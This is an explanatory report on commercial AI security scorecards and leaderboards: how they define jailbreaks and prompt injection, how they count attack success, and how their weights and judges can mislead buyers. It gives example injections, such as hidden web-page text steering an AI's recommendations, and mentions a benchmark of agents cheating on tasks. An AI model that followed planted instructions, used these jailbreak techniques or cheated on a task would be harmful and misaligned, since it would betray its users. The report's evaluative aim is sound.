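# Commercial AI security scorecards and the incentives that shape them

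## What are AI security scorecards, and who publishes them?

An AI security scorecard is a published score or ranking of AI models by how well they resist attack or refuse harmful requests. Security companies, benchmark firms and nonprofits publish them, and other companies consult them when choosing a model. Suppose an insurer wants an assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies, and is choosing between xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two models were almost level in late November 2026 in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a monthly ranking from the research arm of the network-security company F5. Grok 4.7 was third with 93.31 points and Claude Opus 5 was fifth with 93.05. But in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests AI agents on office tasks, attacks succeeded in 33.3% of test cases against Grok 4.7 and 10.0% against Claude Opus 5.

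The insurer's choice between the two models matters a good deal by PromptArmor's results, but not by F5's. Both results may be correct, because the two companies attack models in different ways and count different things. F5 also lists a configuration called "Grok 4.7 High", whereas PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort (the setting that governs how long a model reasons before it answers).

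### The vocabulary

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer has tried to make it refuse. For example, a developer might train a model for children's parties to refuse to explain how card tricks work. If a user asks for a short story in which an old magician teaches a card trick to an apprentice, and the model includes the full explanation in the story, the user's request is a jailbreak.

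In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, a hotel might put white text on its white web page telling any AI system to recommend that hotel first, and a traveller who asked for an impartial comparison would get a biased one. The insurer has particular reason to worry about this kind of attack because its assistant will read mail from strangers all day. Publishers use the term loosely. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's own crafted input that overrides a model's restrictions, which is a jailbreak in the sense above. Lakera, which sells AI security software, separates direct manipulation by the user from indirect attacks planted in documents, and only the indirect kind is prompt injection in the narrow sense.

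Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard for AI models* (2025) gives the example of an automated attacker that might try to trick a bank's customer-support chatbot into disclosing credit card numbers, so that the bank can learn of the flaw before a thief does. People also do red teaming. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs public contests in which anyone may try to break anonymous models, and has paid out more than $1 million in prizes.

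Red teaming usually produces an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals or attempts that succeed. Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, says a jailbreak score of 18% means that 18% of the jailbreak tests succeeded. Counting goals can give a very different rate from counting attempts. If testers try ten times to get each of ten secrets from the party model, and get each secret exactly once, then 10% of attempts succeeded and 100% of goals did. Gray Swan counted attempts in its November 2026 contest, where the rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

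Each test also needs a judge to decide whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. If the party model says only that the magician "had a second ace somewhere", one judge might decide that it revealed the secret and another might not. People cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies, so testers often have a language model evaluate them against written criteria, a method described in Trend Micro's *LLM as a Judge*. Two tests with the same name can have different judges. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, Stanford's safety leaderboard grades replies to the HarmBench set of harmful requests with its own classifier, a program that labels each reply safe or unsafe, while the original test used a different one.

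A guardrail is a filter or monitor around a model that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. For the party model, it might be a separate program that deletes any reply containing the words "up the sleeve". Companies often buy guardrails from a firm other than the model's developer. Safeguards are all of a deployed model's defences. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI includes training that teaches a model to refuse, filters that screen users' requests and the model's replies, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before any answer reaches the user.

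Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A school, for example, could run one on its own computer and leave out any safety filter. A closed model stays on its developer's service, behind whatever filters the developer has installed. Testers therefore have to choose whether to attack a model with or without filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) bases this choice on what a motivated attacker could reach, so the firm tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers. Cisco, the network-equipment maker, tests every model without added guardrails where it can. Cisco's Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley note that some cloud providers impose filters that testers cannot switch off.

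### The publishers

These scorecards are recent. Enkrypt AI (2024) launched the oldest in the table below in May of that year. It covered 36 models at launch, according to VentureBeat's *Looking for reliable AI*, and now covers more than 200. The two newest date from the first days of December 2026.

| Scorecard | Publisher | Launch | What it ranks | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Safety Leaderboard | Enkrypt AI, security vendor | 6 May 2024 | Over 200 models, by several kinds of risk | Teams picking a model to build on |
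| CASI and ARS Leaderboards | F5 Labs, security vendor (first CalypsoAI) | February 2025 | Leading models, by resistance to attack | Security chiefs, compliance leaders, developers |
| AI Model Risk Index | Lakera, security vendor | June 2025 | 14 models, by how easily an attacker diverts them from their task | Companies deploying AI systems |
| RiskRubric | Cloud Security Alliance, with vendors | September 2025 | Models, by letter grade | Security teams and developers |
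| LLM Security Leaderboard | Cisco, security vendor | March 2026 | Models without added guardrails, by resistance to attack | Organisations deploying chatbots and assistants |
| AI Security Leaderboard | FAR.AI, nonprofit | 29 July 2026 | Safeguards of four models, by the cost of breaking them | Policymakers and the public |
| FrontierBreach | PromptArmor, security vendor | In place by late 2026 | 22 models working as office agents, by ASR | Companies using AI agents |
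| Safety Index | Artificial Analysis, benchmark firm | 1 December 2026 | Models, by refusal of harmful and acceptance of harmless requests | Users and decision-makers choosing a model |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, testing company | About 2 December 2026 | Models, separately on each of 17 benchmarks | The public and the press |

Companies that sell AI security are the largest group of publishers. CalypsoAI, an Irish startup, ranked a dozen models in February 2025 using its own red-teaming product, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. F5 later bought the company and continued the ranking. It now has two leaderboards, which it presented together in February 2026. The Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) covers common jailbreaks and prompt injections, while the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) covers long attacks by an AI agent that adapts as it goes. F5's *Introducing the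 CASI Leaderboards* describes the intended readers as people selecting a production-ready model.

The other vendors measure different things. Lakera gives models roles, such as customer-support bot, and tests how easily an attacker can get them to break the role's rules. Its risk scores in June 2025 ranged from 23.86% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 91.88% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. PromptArmor takes professional tasks from an existing set, GDPval, and plants attacks in the material, with aims such as stealing data or installing ransomware. Enkrypt AI has included bias, toxic language and insecure computer code in its rating, so a model can lose points for faults that no attacker would exploit. Cisco attacks models with single messages and over whole conversations, and sorts the results into four bands, from "Poor" below 50% to "Excellent" at 85% and above. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco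 also uses its findings in AI Defense, a security product it sells. Snyk, which sells tools for finding software flaws, also belongs to this group.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, leads RiskRubric and developed it with three security companies, which Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025) names as Harmonic itself, Haize Labs and Noma. RiskRubric grades models on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. Reavis, who heads the association, gives an example of how he expects a company to use the grades. When a developer asks to use a new model in a customer-facing chatbot, the security team checks the report card to confirm that the model meets the company's minimum for reliability and privacy. The team then sets conditions, such as extra monitoring if the transparency grade is low, or stricter checks on inputs if the model is prone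 to prompt injection. In *RiskRubric Updates* (June 2026), Catteddu announced a second version for the third quarter of that year. It was to extend the grades from models to AI agents and the servers that supply them with tools, and to draw on tests by Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmark firm that also ranks models by general ability, publishes a Safety Index that combines four public tests with one of its own. The index rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. Refusing harmless requests is known as over-refusal, and customers notice it quickly. The firm restricted the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and left bias, manipulation and data privacy for later. The insurer would learn from the index how a model responds to a malicious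 user, but little about how it handles a malicious email. Artificial Analysis drew up the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from more than twenty other organisations, including Cisco and Gray Swan, which publish their own scorecards.

Gray Swan, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models for the laboratories that build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its platform, according to the company's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026). The Frontier Hazard Tracker holds 78 reports, one per model, and several of its benchmarks involve no attacker. One measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon did in 8.0%. The tracker's page has no launch date, but its newest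 changes are from 2 December 2026. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), an article from the same day, appears to describe it.

FAR.AI ranks AI models by its estimate of what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked across every field tested cost $58. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

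### Grades of companies, and developers' own reports

A scorecard of models is easy to confuse with a grade for a company. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a name close to that of the Artificial Analysis ranking, but it grades nine AI developers. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including governance, risk assessment and the companies' published safety frameworks, and gave each company letter grades. The evidence included results of model tests, company documents and answers to a survey.

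A company can receive a poor grade while one of its models ranks well, because the two results measure different things. In the July 2026 edition, xAI received a failing grade and was advised, among other things, to build a substantial safety team. Four months later, its Grok 4.7 placed third in F5's ranking. The panel had assessed the company's conduct, using evidence up to 3 June, while F5 had tested one model by attacking it. A company grade also doesn't help a buyer choose between two models from the same developer, such as Claude Opus 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

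The other document is the system card, a report in which a developer describes the safety tests it ran on a new model. FAR.AI complains that in such accounts developers have described safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Readers can see that the model has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's. Outside testers also contribute to system cards, though the developer publishes them. RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reports that 11 recent system cards name Gray Swan as a security evaluator.

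### What a buyer has to ask of a score

The insurer should first check exactly what the testers attacked, including the model's version, effort setting and any safeguards, because each of these can change the result. A score for a model without safeguards is useful to a company that will add its own, but it does not describe the product that customers of the developer's own service use.

The tests also differ in the kind of attack and the harm it aims at. FAR.AI tested whether a model would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. PromptArmor tested whether a poisoned document could make an office agent act against its employer, which is much closer to the insurer's problem.

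To interpret a score, a reader needs to know whether it counts goals, attempts, test cases or dollars, whether high is good or bad, who or what judged the results, and whether models are penalized for refusing harmless requests. The date also matters, because a ranking from June 2025 contains none of the models the insurer is considering.

The buyer should also find out who ran the test, what else that organisation sells and to whom, and whether anyone outside could repeat it. Cisco states in its leaderboard's disclaimer that it does not guarantee that any model is safe or fit for a particular use, and that users must make their own assessment. For the insurer, that means deciding which attacks to try on its own email assistant before customers start writing to it.

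## How is a score calculated?

To score a model's resistance with a single number, a tester has to decide which harms to include, which attacks to try, who judges the replies and how to combine the judgements. FAR.AI's July 2026 test is a convenient example because *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) gives the details of these decisions, including the pass marks.

### One test from start to finish

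The researchers chose five domains of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. For each domain they collected 72 attacker goals, meaning harmful requests that a jailbreak tries to get answered. Half of these have an openly stated harmful purpose, and the other half are requests for technical details that have little use except to do harm. A question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd would not qualify for the second half, because removing the mention of the crowd leaves an ordinary question about guns.

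The researchers jailbroke an open-weight model and used it to draft the technical goals. Two specialists, drawn from two outside companies, then reviewed each goal. The two reviewers agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the same facts can have industrial uses. As a check, the researchers also sent the goals to the models without any jailbreak, and every model refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives goals.

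Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They include role-play, imitation of technical documents, false claims of authority and text encodings. Each attack combines several techniques, and more than 100 million combinations are possible. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All of them are static, meaning their wording does not change in response to the model. The researchers left out adaptive attacks, which can be stronger but cost much more to run.

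Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 goals would have taken 540,000 prompts for each model. The researchers therefore began with eight goals per domain and kept only the attacks that worked on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals, kept those that worked on at least half, and tested these on the full set of 72. This saves a lot of money and rarely discards a highly effective attack. An attack that works three times in four would fail the eight-goal screen less than 3% of the time.

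GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the replies. It scored each one from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance to the goal, and the share of a prepared list of harmful details that the reply contained. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful details. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work in practice. The judge also missed 23.6% of the successes that the team's own experts identified in a sample. When an attacker wants an action instead of an answer, a tester can avoid some of these problems by using a program to check the result, such as whether a file was sent to an outside address. PromptArmor lists "deterministic verification" as part of its method.

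Timm and colleagues counted the attacks that survived the screens and worked on at least 54 of the 72 goals in any one domain, and called these universal jailbreaks. They did not average the attacks' success rates, so an attack that worked on 53 goals added nothing to the count. The count also gives every domain the same weight, so a jailbreak for cyber attacks adds as much as one for nuclear materials. Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

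Before publishing, FAR.AI sent the full report to the developers so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. The public version omits details that would help someone repeat the attacks. FAR.AI also converted the counts into dollars, using a separate formula given at the end of this section.

### The chance that one attempt works

The simplest score is a raw success rate. For its tests of chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, so lower is better. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

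Even success rates this low matter because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At 5.7%, that chance would be about 95%.

Attempts are not really independent, though, because their success depends heavily on who makes them. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, participants sent about 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, managed a break. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, but many probably sent only a few and gave up, while the successful ones averaged 133 breaks each. The 2.8% rate therefore understates how often a skilled attacker succeeds and overstates it for most other participants.

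### Averages and weights

Cisco combines two rates, one for single-turn attacks (a single message) and one for multi-turn attacks (made in a conversation, where the attacker can change approach after a refusal). *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) describes both tests on 15 closed models. Each model received 2,006 single messages and, on average, about 470 multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn rate counts attacks, not conversations, and a typical conversation contained almost five attacks.

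Cisco's leaderboard gives equal weight to a model's resistance to single-turn and multi-turn attacks, as Sambamoorthy and colleagues explain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resisted 97.26% of the single-turn attacks and 75.32% of the multi-turn ones, so it would score 86.3. That is in the "Excellent" band, which begins at 85, while "Good" runs from 70 to 84 and "Fair" from 50 to 69. A buyer who read only the label would not learn that about one in four multi-turn attacks had succeeded. If Cisco gave multi-turn attacks three quarters of the weight, the same results would produce a score of 80.8 and the label "Good".

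The weights can also decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A resists 95% of single-turn attacks and 55% of multi-turn attacks, while model B resists 80% and 75%. If both types of attack are weighted equally, model B scores higher, with 77.5 to model A's 75. If single-turn attacks get 70% of the weight, model A scores higher, with 83 to model B's 78.5.

| Weight on single-turn attacks | Weight on multi-turn attacks | Model A | Model B | Leader |
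|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 65 | 76.25 | B |
| 50% | 50% | 75 | 77.5 | B |
| 75% | 25% | 85 | 78.75 | A |

At equal weights, B leads by 2.5 points. With 75% of the weight on single-turn attacks, A leads by 6.25 points and reaches Cisco's top band. The two models tie when single-turn attacks carry about 57% of the weight. No single weight is right for every company. A company whose chatbot holds long conversations with the public has good reason to choose B, while one that only uses a model to sort documents one at a time may be better off with A. Cisco also shows the two rates separately for each model, and these would be more useful to either company than the combined score.

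Averaging across kinds of harm raises a similar problem. Enkrypt AI runs five tests, for bias, harmful content, toxic language, insecure code, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). The plain average of the five attack success rates is the model's risk score, and Enkrypt AI turns this into a rating out of 5. It publishes three points on the scale: a risk score of 0 earns a rating of 5, a score of 25 earns 3, and a score of 62.5 earns 0. These points lie on a straight line:

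rating = 5 − 0.08 × risk score

A model that fails half of the insecure-code tests and nothing else has a risk score of 10 and a rating of 4.2. A model that fails half of the weapons tests and nothing else gets the same score and rating, although most people would regard it as more dangerous.

Enkrypt AI also publishes a weighted score, which makes the comparison worse. The weights come from a list of the ten main security risks of language models, compiled by the software security nonprofit OWASP. The top entry on the list is worth 10 points, the next 9, and so on down to 1. Enkrypt AI weights each test by adding up the points for every entry it falls under. Insecure code falls under three entries and gets a weight of 18, and bias falls under two and gets 17. Help with CBRN weapons falls under only prompt injection, the top entry, so it gets 10. In the example above, the model that writes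 insecure code would have a weighted risk of 13.8, and the model that helps with weapons only 7.7. The weights depend on how many entries a harm falls under, which has little to do with how many people it could hurt.

Enkrypt AI also compares performance with risk by dividing a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, by its risk score. When risk scores are low, small differences between them change the ratio a lot. For example, if two models both score 80% on MMLU but have risk scores of 1% and 2%, their ratios are 80 and 40.

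RiskRubric averages an even wider range of qualities into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F. Security originally made up 25% of the total, reliability and privacy 20% each, transparency and safety 15% each, and reputation 5%. For the second version, Catteddu announced that a pillar called "excessive agency", which concerns whether a system stays within its assigned limits, would replace reputation. Security would count for 20% and each of the other five pillars for 16%, with some adjustment for the type of system.

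The change would raise the total of a model that scores well on everything except security. A model with 40 for security and 95 for everything else would go from 81.25 under the old weights to 84 under the new ones. The security grade is therefore a better guide than the total for a company that wants to know how well a model resists attack. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), the underlying scores combine the impact and likelihood of attacks with their success rates.

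RiskRubric's second version was also to include a confidence index, which depends on the number of separate testing tools, or "scanners", that contributed to a score. This number is useful because a score from one tool may reflect that tool's blind spots, but it does not show whether the scanners agreed. The count would be three whether the scanners gave a model 30, 60 and 90 or all gave it 60.

### Severity and difficulty

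CASI, F5's index for common attacks, runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. It gives simple and complex attacks different weights because F5 objects to plain success rates, which treat all attacks alike. *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (F5, 2025) illustrates the problem by contrasting breaking a bicycle lock with getting hold of nuclear launch codes. F5 also looks for each model's "Defensive Breaking Point", the easiest route to a successful attack and the least computing power it requires.

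A buyer might want a score to include both severity and difficulty, but the two can rank models differently. Suppose a trivial trick gets one model to write insults, while another gives away something dangerous, but only after a long and expensive attack. Which model scores higher depends on CASI's weights, and F5's description does not state them.

ARS, F5's score for resistance to adaptive AI agents, also runs from 0 to 100. F5 calculates it from how sophisticated an attacker has to be, how long the system holds out, and how much an attacker learns from failed attempts. A refusal that reveals which words triggered a filter, for example, helps the attacker write a better message next time. As with CASI, F5 publishes no weights for the three parts. Two systems could both score 80 even if one gave way quickly to a very sophisticated attack and the other slowly to a crude one.

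A model's CASI score can also change while its name stays the same. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 91.49 in May 2026, 74.73 in June, 76.08 in July and 91.68 in August, according to F5 Labs. F5 adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library every month, so the June attacks may have been harder. OpenAI may also have changed the model or its filters. Readers cannot tell from the score alone what caused the drop. GPT-5.4 Nano's ARS hardly changed over the same period, at 87.22 in May, 88.22 in July and 87.48 in August.

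Scores at the top of the table often differ by much less than these monthly swings. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* put Claude Fable 5 first with 98.01 and two other Anthropic models within 0.6 points of it. Grok 4.5 came last with 45.20.

F5 publishes two further figures beside each score. The "risk-to-performance ratio" is, despite its name, apparently not a ratio. F5's published figures fit this sum almost everywhere:

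(0.6 × CASI + 0.4 × performance) ÷ 100

Performance here is a model's average result on tests of general ability. On F5 Labs' leaderboard in November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest CASI, 98.00, but a performance of only 23.2%, for a combined figure of 0.68. Claude Opus 5.5 had a CASI of 92.00 and a performance of 57.6%, for a combined figure of 0.78. A buyer who sorted by the combined figure would choose Claude Opus 5.5 despite its lower security score. The combined figure can also fall while security improves. Between August and November, Claude Sonnet 5's CASI rose slightly, but its combined figure fell from 0.75 to 0.68 because its listed performance dropped from 41.7% to 23.2%.

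The other figure, "cost of security", appears to be the price of running the model divided by its CASI as a fraction of 100. For Claude Fable 5 in August, a price of 60 divided by 0.98 gives the published 61.22. Most models in the top ten have a CASI above 70, so the division raises their prices by less than 43%, and the column mainly shows which models are cheapest to run. In November 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had a cost of security of 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of 18.78, almost ninety times as much, although Claude's CASI was 23 points higher. A year later, F5 listed GPT-6 Luna at 0.00, which looks like a missing price.

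Snyk's *AI Model Risk Intelligence* (2026) defines risk as likelihood times impact, a formula that security teams have long applied to other risks. Scores range from 0 to 1000, and lower is better. Likelihood comes from the attack success rate, and impact is the damage the attacker could do. Snyk weights impact by how a company plans to use the model, because stolen credentials are a bigger worry with a coding agent than with a customer chatbot. It also scores attacks by the user separately from attacks hidden in documents.

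Multiplying impact by likelihood has a drawback that Snyk itself points out: a rare but catastrophic attack gets a low score. Suppose that impact runs from 0 to 1000 and likelihood from 0 to 1. An attack that would do the maximum damage but works only 2% of the time scores 20, while one that does a tenth of the damage and works 80% of the time scores 80. Snyk considers this the right order because it puts frequent and damaging attacks at the top of a team's list. That is reasonable for nuisances that recur every day, but much less reasonable for a disaster that a company could not survive once, particularly when an attacker can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon.

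Snyk's scores are also easy to misread across categories. Snyk mentions a score of 397 for GPT-3.5 on unsafe content and 317 for GPT-4 on bias and fairness. The scores concern different harms, so they do not show that GPT-4 is the safer model.

### Refusals and helpful answers

None of the formulas above penalizes a model for being useless, except in F5's and Enkrypt AI's extra columns. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis does, because it also counts answers to harmless requests from the same areas as the harmful ones. For example, the children's-party model from the previous section would lose points if it refused to say when Houdini was born. The index is a "refusal-weighted mean" of the percentage of harmful requests refused and the percentage of harmless ones answered, so refusing a harmful request counts for more than answering a harmless one.

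An over-cautious model's score depends heavily on how much more weight the scorecard gives to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so in an ordinary weighted average its score equals the weight on refusals. If that weight were two thirds, the model would score 67 and rank ahead of one that managed 60% on both measures, even though very few customers would want a model that refuses everything.

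HiveTrace, which ranks guardrails, deals with the same trade-off differently. It combines the share of harmful content that a filter catches and the share of safe content that it lets through using a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. A filter that blocks everything gets zero. A filter that catches 99% of harmful content but lets through only 40% of safe content gets 57, whereas a plain average would give it 69.5. HiveTrace also uses the harmonic mean to combine related sets of tests, so that good results on easy tests cannot make up for a bad result on a hard one. However, one faulty test can drag down the score of a good filter.

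Both methods produce a single number, which doesn't show a buyer whether a model complies too often or refuses too often. A model that errs slightly in either direction could score 85. A hospital whose doctors need to discuss poisons would mind excessive refusals more, while a school would probably prefer a model that refuses too often.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI gives its main results in dollars. The basic calculation divides the money spent on attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, so the search must have cost around $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 jailbreaks at $278 each come to about $5,000.

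The average of $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that Timm and colleagues count as universal, meaning that it passes the 75% mark in at least one domain. Against Grok 4.5, no attack passed that mark in biology. But FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, presented the $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every domain.

The average cost per jailbreak is also an odd measure of what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose that testers spend the same amount on each of two models and find ten universal jailbreaks against each. Both models then have the same average cost. But if the first model's ten jailbreaks are all small variations on a single trick and the second model's are ten different tricks, an attacker will probably find a jailbreak sooner against the second model, because any of the ten tricks would work.

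Timm and colleagues therefore worked out a fuller estimate. They imagine an attacker who goes through a list of possible jailbreaks in random order, tests each on eight requests, and drops it if it works on fewer than four. The attacker tests each survivor on up to 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish an attack that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time with reasonable confidence. The search ends with the first jailbreak that passes. The estimated cost is:

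price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before a success × correction for near-duplicates

In an invented example, each attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in ten survives the screen. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × (103 − 8) = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal and near-duplicates make the search 50% longer, the search costs $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. Without the screen, testing every candidate on 103 requests would cost about $155.

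The researchers calculated both versions from their own results:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosive | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
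| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Every entry for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is "over $14,200". Simple division ranks the models in the same order, and the order did not change when Timm and colleagues varied the screen size, the 75% threshold and the other settings. The dollar amounts are much less stable. The typical price for Grok 4.5 ranged from $122 to $323 with screens of 1 to 30 requests.

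The ranking of the domains is also less stable. FAR.AI's announcement said cyber was Grok's weakest domain, because simple division gave a price of only $24. In the fuller estimate, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which the team found a jailbreak. Both calculations give the same answer on whether Grok 4.5 was easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they differ on which domain Grok's developer should fix first.

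An entry of "over $14,200" is a lower bound, used when testers found no working attack. If a tester tries 1,000 attacks and none of them works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues put an upper limit of this kind into the formula when they have no successes to count. The result depends heavily on how many attacks they tried. If they had tried twice as many at the same cost per attempt and still found nothing, the figure would have been roughly twice as high. Grok 4.5 has the same figure for biology as Claude Fable 5 has in every domain, but this does not mean that their defences are equally strong, because either model might cost $15,000 or $1 million to break.

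The price per attempt comes from what the developer charges for its model. If xAI halved its charges and changed nothing else, Grok would become half as expensive to break by this measure. The formula leaves out the attacker's time and the effort of opening a new account whenever the developer closes the old one. It also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues recommend using the prices to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay.

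Skill matters more than any of these factors. The published prices are calculated as if the attacker picks combinations at random. Of the 500 attacks the red-teamer put together by hand, 231 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 against Grok 4.5. Someone who picked at random from that list would have a 77% chance of getting an attack that works reliably against Grok in at least one domain.

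## When does a higher score mean a safer model?

Two equally safe models can get different attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), who all work at Microsoft, give two conditions for a sound comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures that quantity accurately. A trial that followed everyone for three years but recorded some dead patients as living would fail this one.

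An ASR estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker makes, and what the attacker can do, including how many times they can try. If two testers differ on any of these, their rates estimate different probabilities.

### One try or many

Readers easily overlook how many tries are behind a score. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an old Meta model. An attack called Generation Exploitation scored 89%, while GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to a request, scored 31%. But the testers collected only one reply per request for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they collected 392 replies per request (eight under each of 49 settings) and judged the most promising one.

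If each try independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. An attack that rarely works can therefore get a nearly perfect score if the tester counts it as successful when any one of many tries works.

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are) raised to 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests much of the jailbreaks'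 apparent effectiveness came from repeated tries.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the experiment on the same model at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one try at each of 50 plain requests, the ASR was 0%. With 100 tries at each, it was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three automated judges they used. One of the researchers read the replies and put the figure at about 42%. Repetition did break the model's refusals, but two of the judges greatly overestimated how often.

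It is reasonable to count success over one try per request or over many, but the choice can decide which of two models looks safer. Suppose model A always answers 20% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of answering any harmful request on each try. With one try per request, A's ASR is 20% and B's is 5%. With 50 tries, A's is still 20% but B's is 92%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) argues for counting over many tries because real attackers can automate their attempts.

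*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as a success only if every try works. An attack that works 90% of the time would score 90% with one try but only 35% with ten. This is a reasonable way to measure how dependable an attack is, but the result isn't comparable to a rate that counts a request as a success if any try works.

### Harmful requests that are harmless

A test can also fail the second condition if some of its "harmful" requests are harmless. The 160 requests above were written for the earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Without any jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the requests "succeeded", depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the figure was 80% or more. One adult-content request was for tips on using adult dating apps.

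Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one request would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write policy proposals for a candidate, without giving details. In the sample replies, Meta's Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly broke the policy. Yet the earlier study had reported an ASR of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which made OpenAI's ban on political campaigning look ineffective. On these ten requests, a model could improve its score mainly by over-refusing.

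Comparisons between categories have a similar problem. If a model has an ASR of 60% for adult content and 20% for hate speech, it may be worse at refusing adult content, or the test's adult content requests may be milder.

### When the judge is wrong

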